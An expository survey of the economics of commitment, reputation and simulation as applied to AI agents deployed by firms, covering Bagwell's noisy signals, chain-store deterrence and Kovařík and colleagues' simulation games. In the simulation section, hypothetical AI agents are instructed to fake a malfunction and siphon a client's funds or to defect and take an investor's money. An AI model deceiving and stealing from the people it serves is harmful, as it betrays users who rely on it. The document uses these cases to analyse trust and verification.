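Economists studied this kind of commitment long before anyone could apply it to AI agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea of a commitment device to the economist Thomas Schelling's writings of 1956 and 1960, and gives the example of a player who hands the game over to an agent with irreversible instructions. According to Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Schelling pointed out that a commitment helps only if the player cannot reverse it and can reliably communicate it to the rival.

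*Commitments with Third Parties* considers an irrevocable contract after which the player who hired the agent, the agent and the opponent can all bargain again. The player then never does better than it could have done alone. To gain anything, it has to cut off its own contact with the agent or the agent's contact with the opponent. The chain-store game shows why. Once the entrant is in, a fight gives both sides −1, while yielding gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 0, so all three parties can gain by agreeing on yielding and sharing the surplus. An owner who can send its AI agent new instructions after entry, or swap the agent after inspection, has the same problem.

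*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players act through agents under irrevocable contracts that everyone knows, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The one-town game has two such outcomes, one where the entrant stays out and one where it enters and the incumbent yields. Visible contracts therefore favour the incumbent only if it is the one able to use them.

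Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether secret contracts can also work as commitments. An entrant that can't see the contract can't base its decision on it, so the incumbent chooses the contract that does best against whatever it expects the entrant to do, just as it would choose an action for itself. Katz concluded that secret contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, provided that everyone knows that the owner and the agent have the same preferences and that some contract solves the usual problems between them. Katz expects that these conditions usually won't hold. When they don't, contract terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, a manager paid by market share might fight for it even when the owner would rather not.

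Katz's theorem also leaves open whether a secret contract can deter entry. The one-town game has a Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. Only subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out, and a secret contract might restore it. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that it often will, as long as the other side can see that there is an agent.

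Their example is a bargaining game over $6. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers only $1. But the responder can hire an agent to play instead, at some cost. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and a weak contract pays it for accepting either offer. The proposer can see the agent but not the contract. Offering $1 earns the proposer $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 earns the proposer $1 for certain. The proposer should therefore offer $5 if it thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

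In some equilibria, the responder hires no agent because it fears the proposer would assume the contract is weak. Koçkesen and Ok find that assumption unreasonable. A responder with a weak agent gets the same $1 as one with no agent, but also has to pay for the agent. No responder would choose that, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the contract is tough. If the agent costs less than $4 in total, the responder then hires one and gets the high offer.

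By the same reasoning, an entrant would infer that an agent standing in for the owner is there to fight. However, this inference holds only if the agent has no other use, and Koçkesen and Ok assume that it does nothing but decide for the owner. Firms install AI agents mainly because they are cheap and work at all hours, so an entrant that meets one learns little about its instructions.

### Dispositions that others can read

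A person's temperament can commit them to a course of action, as a hired agent can, if others can detect it. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie, but someone known to blush when lying is easier to trust and so gets opportunities that others don't. Frank models which tastes people would have if tastes survived by helping people commit to actions that will later look unattractive.

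Later work modeled detection explicitly. In the indirect evolutionary approach, individuals act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs, which may be quite different, determine which preferences spread. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference and lets each player observe the opponent's with a fixed probability. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends this to games where the two sides come from separate populations, as incumbents and entrants do.

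If nobody can observe preferences, unusual ones bring no strategic benefit. Only Nash equilibrium outcomes are stable, and individuals who want the highest actual payoff have the advantage. If everyone can observe preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, because of the "secret handshake". Suppose a population is stuck in an inefficient habit, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A few newcomers who recognise and cooperate with each other, but defect against everyone else, will do better than the rest and spread.

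The handshake can work even when observation is poor. As Pardo (2017) summarises the result in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, even a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by changing its own plan alone, can become unstable when players only very rarely observe each other's preferences. Tu and Juang give a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection is unstable at any positive probability of observation. There is no threshold like 1/3 because the newcomers lose nothing when they go unrecognised among ordinary players, whereas a fighting incumbent loses 1 each time an entrant fails to recognise it.

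Another of Tu and Juang's results seems to contradict the threshold. In a two-player game, a strict Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto-efficient remains stable whatever the probability of observation. Entry followed by yielding is such an outcome in the one-town game, so it should remain stable even if entrants always see what kind of incumbent they face. Yet a fighting incumbent that entrants always recognised would earn 2 instead of 0, and should spread.

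Tu and Juang let entrants' preferences evolve too, and ask only whether some mix of preferences could keep the outcome stable. Suppose entrants have evolved to like entering so much that they enter even when they can see that the incumbent is designed to fight. Incumbents that fight then get −1 every time and die out. The threshold of 1/3 applies to entrants with ordinary preferences, which stay out when they can see that the incumbent will fight. But when there are no fighting incumbents, stubborn entrants earn no more than ordinary ones, so nothing in particular keeps them numerous.

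Pardo distinguishes how often players observe each other from how much each observation reveals. If each observation is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium stays stable, no matter how often players observe each other. Accurate observation can change such an outcome even if it is only occasional.

### A sign that is sometimes wrong

In the calculation with p, an entrant that saw the design never misread it. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that a player who moves first loses the advantage of doing so if the other side sees the move with even a tiny error.

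Suppose that in the one-town game, installing the fighting design lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.1. The entrant then gets a report, "bound" or "normal", which is wrong 1% of the time. If the entrant is certain that the incumbent has installed the design, it treats a "normal" report as an error and stays out. But then the incumbent could skip the installation, avoid the 0.1 loss and still face no entry. The entrant's certainty would be mistaken, so this can't be an equilibrium.

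Now suppose the entrant is certain that the incumbent has not installed the design and will yield. A report of "bound" must then be one of the 1% that are wrong, so the entrant dismisses it and enters. If the incumbent installed the design, it would lose 0.1 on the installation and 1 in the fight that followed, so it doesn't. Everyone's expectations are therefore correct, and this is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (where nobody randomises). The incumbent earns 0 in it. The result is the same even if only one report in a million is wrong.

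The argument needs the installation cost, though any positive amount will do. If the design were free, an incumbent facing an entrant that was sure to stay out would have no reason to leave it out, since it never has to carry out the threat. Bagwell's own example is a market where the first firm commits itself by producing a large quantity, and that is costly if the second firm takes no notice. (A small cost of looking can do the same damage even when the sign is perfect, as *The Fragility of Commitment* shows.)

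A view of the design that the entrant gets only half the time can be worth more than a report with 99% accuracy, because the view never misleads. An entrant that sees the design has proof, which it can't explain away however sure it was that incumbents yield. Even if every entrant that saw nothing came in, the incumbent would earn 3 × ½ − 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 by installing the design, so not installing it is no longer an equilibrium. A short program that some entrants can read and verify is evidence of this kind. Test scores or an auditor's opinion of a large model's goals are closer to Bagwell's report, since an entrant that is sure enough of its prior belief can always attribute them to error.

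### Does the noise really destroy commitment?

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria where players randomise. When the noise is small, the game always has such an equilibrium close to the commitment outcome.

With the numbers above, the incumbent installs the design with probability 99%. The entrant stays out after a "bound" report and enters about 5% of the time after a "normal" one. A false "normal" report about an incumbent with the design (0.99 × 0.01) is as likely as a true one about an incumbent without it (0.01 × 0.99), so an entrant that receives a "normal" report thinks a fight exactly 50% likely and is willing to randomise. The small risk of entry is just enough to make the design worth installing. The incumbent earns about 1.90, almost exactly what it would earn if the entrant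 saw its choice perfectly.

This equilibrium depends on the few incumbents that skip the installation. Because of them, a "normal" report might be true, so entrants have a reason to pay attention to reports. The equilibrium also survives much higher error rates. At this installation cost, it exists as long as the report is right at least 62% of the time. For Bagwell's own payoffs, Turocy (2016) computes in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that the minimum is 75%.

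Both games have a third equilibrium, where the first mover hardly ever commits and gains almost nothing, so the existence of an equilibrium near full commitment doesn't settle what will happen. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory for choosing between equilibria, and it selects the one near full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of the reply to any number of players. They showed that, for almost all payoffs, the game with small noise has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

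However, the reply may fail if the incumbent has to buy its design from someone else. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar 2009) shows that the near-commitment equilibrium disappears when the first player needs an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. In the one-town game, the incumbent randomises only because it is indifferent between buying the design at 0.1 and going without. A seller of fighting agents could therefore raise its chance of a sale from 99% to 100% by lowering its price slightly. But once every incumbent buys, entrants ignore the reports, so no incumbent will pay anything for the design. This could matter for AI agents, which many firms will buy from a few developers.

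Huck and Müller tested the dispute in a laboratory with economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. A leader chose between a commitment action and the action they would choose if they couldn't commit. A follower saw a signal of this choice and then chose an action. The leader earned 4.80 marks if they committed and the follower gave way, and 3.20 marks if neither side treated the first move as a commitment. The players met a new partner every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The experimenters varied how often the signal was wrong and told the players the rate.

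| How often the signal was wrong | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When the signal was noticeably unreliable, the first round looked somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but play moved away from his prediction as players gained experience. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers should disregard a signal of commitment. Across all the noisy sessions, they did so in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% in the session without noise. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, and leaders noticed, so more of them committed. The odd decline in the session with perfect signals seems to have come from boredom, since the players had understood the game by the second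 round and some then tried something else.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have been playing van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' choices fit it well, but there is less evidence on followers, because few of them saw a signal that the leader hadn't committed. The results are stronger evidence against Bagwell's argument than for this equilibrium, because people who simply trust a usually accurate signal would behave in much the same way.

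Theoretical work by Oechssler and Schlag (1997) also supports Bagwell. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* models populations of players that gradually learn, imitate or switch to more successful strategies. When there is noise, commitment can disappear under all but one of the processes studied. The exception always leads to commitment, but it requires players to know the state of the whole population and keep moving towards the best reply. In the most common model, where strategies spread faster the more they earn above the average, play that starts near van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium circles around it without settling. The equilibrium without commitment is strict, so play that starts close enough is drawn into it, and the range of starting points from which this happens does not vanish as the noise does.

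Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations whose members occasionally try strategies at random. In the very long run, these populations almost always end up without commitment if they have more players than one divided by the error rate, which means more than 100 players for an error rate of 1%. The ten-round experiment can't test this prediction, but it does suggest that Bagwell's equilibrium is hard to reach when people start out believing what they see. Populations of AI agents might reach it more easily if they start out expecting everyone to yield, or if their developers have trained them to reason from equilibrium.

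### A commitment device in the chain-store game

Reputation matters again once there are many towns. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that an incumbent might be tough because it had committed itself to fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, find that a rational incumbent would not choose such a commitment. In their version of Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals enter every town and the incumbent never fights, so Selten's paradox returns.

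In the model, the incumbent has access to a commitment device with a small probability, too small to deter an entrant if there were only one town. An incumbent with the device chooses a complete plan at the start for whether to fight or yield in each town, and can't depart from it later. The plan can't be random. Everyone then sees a signal of the plan that is almost always correct but could show any plan. An incumbent without the device can also announce a plan but isn't bound by it, so the signal shows what the incumbent plans to do without showing whether the plan is binding.

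Suppose first that entrants can't see the plan, and that the 1% of incumbents with access to the device plan to fight in all 20 towns. Planning to fight in the 20th town makes sense only if the 20th entrant is certain to stay out, because a fight there deters nobody later. But if sticking to the plan in the first 19 towns were certain to keep the 20th entrant out, incumbents without the device would act the same way in those towns. The 20th entrant would then learn nothing from the record, so it would still think the incumbent 99% likely to yield, and it would enter.

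The incumbent with the device is therefore better off leaving the last fight out of its plan. The 19th town then becomes the last where it would fight, and the same argument rules out that fight, and so on back to the first town. A binding plan was supposed to block Selten's induction, which applied to the incumbent's decisions after entry, but here the induction applies to the choice of the plan.

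Adding the noisy signal doesn't change the outcome, for the reason Bagwell gave. In equilibrium, entrants already know which plan an incumbent with the device would choose, so they treat a signal of any other plan as an error. Incumbents without the device announce the same plan as those with it, so entrants can't use the signal to tell which kind they face either, and they ignore it.

Adolph and Wolfstetter admit that allowing random plans might create other equilibria, as it does in Bagwell's game, but they defend their own equilibrium as strict. Two of their other assumptions seem more important for AI agents. The first is that an unbound incumbent can produce the same signal as a bound one. This is true of a published policy or a press release about how an agent will behave, but not of a program that an entrant can read and confirm to be unalterable, so their argument doesn't apply when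 the entrant has that kind of proof.

The model also assumes that every tough incumbent is tough by choice. Adolph and Wolfstetter note that if some incumbents can't help fighting, the model becomes Kreps and Wilson's again, and a normal incumbent has someone to imitate. So if training leaves a few agents with an unintended aggressive streak, those agents could support a reputation for toughness that deliberate commitments would not support when entrants can't verify them.

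*Reputation with noisy precommitment* (Levine and Martinelli, 1998) resolves a similar puzzle. In its model, a long-lived player commits to an action at the start and faces a series of opponents, each of whom gets a noisy signal of that action. The noise vanishes over time, so one would expect a player with a long future to choose the best action to commit to. But opponents who expected this would ignore the signal, and then the player would have no reason to choose that action. Levine and Martinelli show that the paradox disappears if the player sometimes chooses a different action by mistake and the signal is informative enough.

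The one-town game shows why mistakes help. If the report is again wrong 1% of the time, and 2% of incumbents try to install the fighting design but fail while the rest succeed, about two thirds of "normal" reports are true. Entrants then have good reason to enter after a "normal" report and stay out after a "bound" one, which gives incumbents good reason to install the design. Nobody needs to randomise, and an incumbent with the design earns about 1.87.

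Mistakes in the other direction eliminate the equilibrium in which no incumbent commits. Suppose 2% of incumbents have a fighting design for reasons unrelated to entrants, and no one else installs one. Out of 10,000 incumbents, 200 then have the design, and 198 of these get a "bound" report, as do 98 of the 9,800 normal ones. An entrant that sees "bound" should now believe it, since it is true about two thirds of the time, and once entrants believe such reports, every normal incumbent gains by installing the design. This happens because accidental fighters are more common than false reports. With the initial doubt of 1% from the chain-store game, the report would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time, which would be hard to achieve with any present method for reading the goals of a large model.

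## Paying to simulate an agent before acting

In the calculations so far, an entrant either happened to see the incumbent's design or received a free report about it. But running a copy of an AI agent takes time and money, so an entrant has to decide whether to do it, and the incumbent has to choose its agent without knowing what the entrant decided. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this problem.

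Kovařík and colleagues' simulation game starts from an ordinary game in which two players each pick an action from a finite list. One player, the simulator, can pay a fee to learn exactly which action the other has picked and play its best reply, or skip the fee and act without knowing it. The other player picks its action in advance, for example by instructing an AI agent, and the agent either can't tell whether it has been simulated or can't react. They also assume that simulation never makes mistakes and that only one side can do it.

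### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more of it

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000. Alice can trust Bobble or walk out, and if she walks out, neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation, she walks out in every equilibrium because Bobble is too likely to defect.

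Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. Alice always checking and Bobble always cooperating isn't a stable outcome. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then defect.

In one equilibrium, both randomise. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so a check saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7% of $100,000). This equals the fee, so she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly, and she checks 5/6 of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not she checks. If it defects, it earns $150,000 in the 1/6 of cases when she trusts it blindly and nothing otherwise, which also averages $25,000. Alice averages $16,250 after fees.

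Simulation makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, the chance of finding a cooperative AI isn't worth $7,000. She then walks out without checking, so Bobble has nothing to gain by behaving better.

If the fee falls to $700, then in the equilibrium where both randomise, Bobble defects only 0.7% of the time, but Alice still checks 5/6 of the time. She checks just often enough that Bobble gains nothing by defecting, and that rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the fee. Counting checks would therefore miss the effect of the lower fee, which cuts defections by nine tenths. The pattern holds for any fee up to $20,000, above which Alice does better to walk out.

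Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every simulation game, a finite number of breakpoints divide the range of possible fees into intervals. Within each interval, the simulator can keep the same strategy as the fee changes, while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly. Whenever the simulator simulates only some of the time, its expected gain from simulating must equal the fee.

If the fee for simulating is high enough, nobody simulates, and the game is the same as it would be without simulation. If the fee is negative, meaning that someone pays the simulator to run the simulation, it always does so, and the simulated player can then earn its commitment payoff.

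### Who gains when one side can look

Alice and Bobble both gain because their only problem is that Alice can't trust Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. They prove that, barring certain ties in the payoffs, every such game has an equilibrium with some simulation that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without it, once simulation is cheap enough.

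In other games, the players may disagree about whether simulation should be cheap. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never hurt the simulator or help the simulated player. For example, if both players pick a number and the simulator wins when the numbers match, the simulated player needs to be hard to predict, so it prefers simulation to be as expensive as possible.

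The opposite can happen too, as in the following game, which Kovařík and colleagues call a commitment game. The simulator chooses a row, the simulated player chooses a column, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the simulated player 1 more than Right, whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, the simulated player therefore plays Left and the simulator replies with Down, which gives the simulated player 1 and the simulator 2. But if the simulator always simulates, the simulated player does better with Right, because the simulator's best reply is then Up, which gives the simulated player 2 and the simulator 1. This outcome is a second equilibrium when simulation is free and the only one when simulation is subsidised, so the simulator can end up worse off even though simulating is optional.

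Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business together that earns each of them 100. One protects their share with a four-letter password, which the other can try to guess to steal the money. There are about 457,000 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so without simulation the second person doesn't try. If the second person can cheaply simulate the first's choice of password, the theft succeeds. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business.

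Games where each side wants the other to give way, including games of threat, often have three equilibria, one favouring each player and one where both randomise. Subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium that favours the simulated player. Whether this harms the simulator depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Suppose two firms are each choosing a technical standard, and each gets 2 if both adopt its own standard, 1 if both adopt the other firm's, and 0 if they don't match. With subsidised simulation, the simulator adopts the other firm's standard and gets 1. That is less than the 2 it would get if both adopted its own standard, but more than the average of 2/3 that each firm gets when both randomise and often fail to match.

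In some games, both players prefer a moderate simulation fee. This can happen when either player can refuse to take part, and the deal is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the simulated player if the simulator always does.

### An entrant that can simulate the incumbent

The one-town chain-store game is more like the commitment game than like Alice's problem with Bobble. If the incumbent could visibly commit to fighting, it would gain but the entrant would lose.

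This analysis applies the model of Kovařík and colleagues but is not a published result. The incumbent deploys an agent that either fights any entry or yields, and can't change it afterwards. The entrant can pay a fee s, measured in units where successful entry is worth 1, to learn which kind of agent it faces. An entrant that pays the fee enters only if the agent will yield. In the table, the entrant's payoff comes first.

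| What the entrant does | Incumbent's agent fights | Incumbent's agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| Enters blindly | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Stays out blindly | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Simulates | −s, 2 | 1 − s, 0 |

Looking is most valuable when the two kinds of agent are equally common. An entrant that can't look then expects a payoff of 0 whatever it does, while one that can look earns 1 with probability 1/2. A fee above 1/2 is therefore never worth paying. If the fee s is positive but below 1/2, the game has three kinds of equilibrium.

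| Equilibrium | Chance of a fighting agent | What the entrant does | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and yielding | 0 | Enters blindly | 1 | 0 |
| Occasional checks | s | Enters blindly 2/3 of the time, simulates 1/3 | 1 − 2s | 0 |
| Deterrence | At least 1 − s | Stays out blindly | 0 | 2 |

When the entrant looks only some of the time, it is indifferent between looking and entering blindly. Looking avoids a loss of 1 if the agent would fight, so the probability of a fighting agent must equal the fee. The incumbent gets 0 from a yielding agent. With a fighting agent, it loses 1 when the entrant enters blindly (2/3 of the time) and gains 2 when the entrant looks (1/3 of the time), which also averages 0. The same 1/3 is the threshold for an entrant that sees the design by chance. If the fee falls, the incumbent uses fighting agents less often, but the entrant looks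 just as often, as in the trust game.

The incumbent gains nothing from these checks, and they leave the entrant worse off. The entrant would get 1 if everyone expected it to enter without checking, but here it gets 1 − 2s.

The option to simulate an agent affects deterrence even though no entrant uses it in the deterrence equilibrium. An entrant that expects a fight with probability f can pay s to simulate the agent, then enter and earn 1 if the agent would yield, which has probability 1 − f. It stays out without simulating only if 1 − f is no greater than s. At a fee of 0.05, at least 95% of agents must actually be fighters, whereas half would be enough if simulation were impossible. A low fee therefore leaves an incumbent little room to deter entrants with agents that wouldn't fight.

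If someone subsidises simulation, so that s is negative, the entrant always simulates the incumbent's agent. The incumbent then always fields an agent that fights, and the entrant stays out, so deterrence is the only equilibrium. An entrant paid 0.1 to simulate ends up with 0.1, but it could get 1 if it were unable to simulate and everyone expected it to enter. Such an entrant would benefit from making itself visibly unable to simulate.

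The incumbent might want to pay the subsidy itself. If simulating the agent costs the entrant 0.1, the incumbent could pay it 0.2 to do so and still keep 1.8. However, in their later paper on unpredictable randomness, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that such payments would work, because the simulator would be tempted to simulate less thoroughly and keep some of the money. An entrant that already expects a fighting agent has an especially strong reason to take the payment and skip the simulation.

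All of this depends on the entrant staying out when it finds a fighting agent. Both papers assume that the simulator plays a best reply to whatever it learns, which rules out threats by the simulator. If an entrant were bound to enter regardless, an incumbent that fielded a fighting agent against it would earn −1 instead of 0. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the best-reply assumption limits their results, and the limit seems serious for conflicts between two agents that can both make threats.

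### What a very small fee does to commitment

The equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent yields remains at any positive simulation fee. An entrant that is certain the incumbent will yield would learn nothing from simulating the incumbent's agent, so it won't pay to do so. If no entrant simulates the agent, the incumbent has no reason to deploy one that fights.

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies this difficulty in games where a follower can pay to see what a leader has done. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) summarises the result. A small fee completely destroys the value of commitment in equilibria where nobody randomises, but if the fee is low enough, there is also an equilibrium with randomisation that restores it. The pattern is the same as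 with Bagwell's slightly unreliable signals, although here the follower sees the truth whenever it pays.

Deterrence in the chain-store game can work without randomising if every incumbent fields a fighting agent, but only because such an agent doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff when nobody enters. Suppose that fielding one does lower the payoff by 0.1, as in the earlier example with unreliable reports. If entrants always stayed out without checking the agent, the incumbent would gain 0.1 by not fielding a fighting agent, so certain deterrence would no longer be an equilibrium.

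Deterrence still works if both sides randomise. If the fee for looking is s, the incumbent fields a fighting agent with probability 1 − s and a yielding agent otherwise. The entrant looks 5% of the time, however small the fee, and otherwise stays out. A yielding agent saves the incumbent 0.1 but carries a 5% risk of losing 2, so the incumbent earns the same on average with either agent. An entrant that looks pays s for a probability s of earning 1, so it breaks even on average, as it would by staying out. The incumbent earns 1.9 on average, the same as if entrants could always see its agent for free.

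Morgan and Várdy found that this solution fails in contests where the leader can choose any level of effort, such as how much to spend on lobbying. In the contests they study, the leader always has a single most profitable level, so it won't randomise. The follower can work out what that level is, so in equilibrium the follower never pays to see the leader's choice, and the leader does no better than if both had moved at once. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to standard models of firms competing on quantity or price.

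An incumbent choosing between two ready-made agents can still randomise. If it can instead finely adjust its agent's aggressiveness, and each increase has a cost, it may be in the lobbyist's position.

However, the lobbying result depends on the follower being able to predict the leader perfectly. Morgan and Várdy also show that commitment keeps its full value in tournaments if the fee is small. In these tournaments, the follower pays to see the leader's output, which depends on luck as well as effort, so the follower can still learn something even when it knows how hard the leader tried.

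Training an AI agent also involves luck. Suppose that 2% of attempts to produce a fighting agent fail and that simulation costs 0.01. If every incumbent tries to produce one, every entrant simulates, because a 2% chance of finding a yielding agent is worth more than the fee. Incumbents then all have reason to try, and each earns about 1.86 after the 0.1 cost of trying, so this is an equilibrium in which nobody has to randomise. But if entrants expect no incumbent to try, they still enter without simulating, so the equilibrium without commitment remains.

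*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that all these results, in which commitment loses its value, are fragile. A follower ignores or refuses to buy information only if the follower is already certain what the leader will do. In practice, followers nearly always have some doubt about a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so information has some value to them, and commitment can have some value to the leader. The paper cites laboratory experiments by Morgan and Várdy in which commitment kept its value when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive. *The Fragility of Commitment* also reports that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for instance if they sometimes choose a slightly worse option by mistake.

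The running example suggests how much doubt is needed. Suppose that a share a of incumbents have fighting agents for reasons unrelated to entrants, and the rest yield. For an entrant that would otherwise enter blindly, simulating the incumbent's agent is worth a, because it avoids a loss of 1 in that share of cases. If a is smaller than the fee, entrants still enter blindly and the doubt has no effect. The information must therefore be worth more than the fee, whereas Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument might suggest that any positive value is enough.

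If a is larger than the fee, no entrant enters without simulating first, and deterrence is the only outcome left. With the initial doubt of 1% from the chain-store game, this happens when simulation costs less than 1% of what successful entry is worth. If successful entry is worth $1 million, simulation must cost less than $10,000. The small doubt that supported bluffing in a long game can therefore also support real commitments in a single town, because it gives entrants a reason to pay for the simulation.

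*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal of the leader's action to buy. The game then has an equilibrium with randomised strategies that preserves the full value of commitment, even in the kind of game where Morgan and Várdy found that this value disappears. This model probably fits AI agents better than one with a single fixed fee, since an entrant can run a copy of an agent once or a thousand times.

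### Threats that depend on a random draw

So far we have assumed that the entrant learns exactly what the agent will do. If the entrant can learn only the probability that the agent will fight, a threat to fight slightly more than half the time is enough to deter it, as in the earlier example of a published 60% rule.

Threatening to fight only some of the time is better for the incumbent if entry sometimes happens by accident. Suppose the incumbent loses 100 in a fight instead of 1, and one entrant in 100 enters by mistake. An agent that always fights then earns the incumbent 0.98 on average, while one that fights 51% of the time earns 1.47. For very destructive threats, the saving could be large.

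According to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), a player that can openly commit to probabilities never has to do worse than in an equilibrium where both sides move at once. A player that can commit only to a definite action can do worse, as in rock-paper-scissors, where it always loses.

If entrants can predict the draw, they enter whenever the agent is going to yield, so the incumbent does best to fight every time. If predicting the draw costs s, the incumbent must still fight at least 1 − s of the time. The incumbent must also be unable to rig the draw. It would prefer to yield after entry, so an entrant that suspects it of redrawing until the result is "yield" won't take a 51% threat seriously.

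If an entrant has to pay even a small fee to learn the agent's probabilities, it never does so in equilibrium. To deter entrants that check, an incumbent only needs an agent that fights half the time, and such an agent also loses less than a more aggressive one when an entrant comes in without checking. But an entrant that pays and finds this agent expects 0 whether it enters or stays out, so the information isn't worth the fee. The equilibrium with occasional checks therefore disappears. In the equilibria that remain, either the entrant enters and the incumbent yields, or an agent that fights at least half the time deters entry.

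Kovařík and colleagues find the same problem in a trust game. Alice can invest $100,000 with Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Simulating the robot first costs Alice $2,000. If the simulation predicted the robot's choice exactly, the method used for Bobble would give an equilibrium where Bob defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates 80% of the time.

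Now suppose Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities. She would still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob can use one instead of a fully cooperative robot and occasionally steal. He can keep lowering the rate until Alice barely breaks even from trusting the robot. At a cooperation rate of x, trusting it earns her an expected 20x − 100(1 − x) thousand dollars, which is zero at x = 100/120, or 83.3%. At 85% she would still recover her $2,000 fee, but Bob would go lower because she has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust. Alice foresees that she would lose money by looking, so she doesn't look, and in the only equilibrium she walks out.

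Giving Alice a cautious option solves the problem. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which gives each side $10,000 if it cooperates, while defection costs her $25,000 and brings Bob the same amount. She now prefers full trust only if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which means that x is at least 75/85, or 88.2%. If Bob goes below this rate, she switches to partial trust and he earns much less, so he stops there. Full trust in this robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice, enough to pay for the simulation.

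In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time in 92% of games and a robot that always defects in the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200, while both would get nothing if she walked out. How often Bob sends the always-defecting robot is again proportional to the fee. Alice also knows, when she trusts, that even the better robot defects nearly 12% of the time.

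Kovařík and colleagues generalise the negative result to games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. In these games, learning the simulated player's probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The simulated player can plan to treat the simulator badly after every move except the one it wants. This can leave the simulator with no more than it could have guaranteed itself anyway, so it has no reason to pay to learn the probabilities.

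This theorem doesn't cover the chain-store game, even though the incumbent sees entry before it acts. The theorem excludes any response that leaves both sides worse off than some other response would, and a price war does this because both sides would do better if the incumbent yielded. Most serious threats fall outside the theorem for the same reason. The separate calculation for the chain-store game shows that such threats can still deter when simulation reveals only probabilities, although no entrant will pay to simulate the incumbent.

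### What remains of bluffing in poker

Unpredictable randomness can protect secrets that make cooperation possible. In the business with the password, an owner who generates the password at random is safe from someone who can learn only the probabilities, so the two can work together after all. Kovařík and colleagues use this example to show that in some games, both sides can gain when one can learn only the probabilities of the other's actions, but not when it can predict the exact action.

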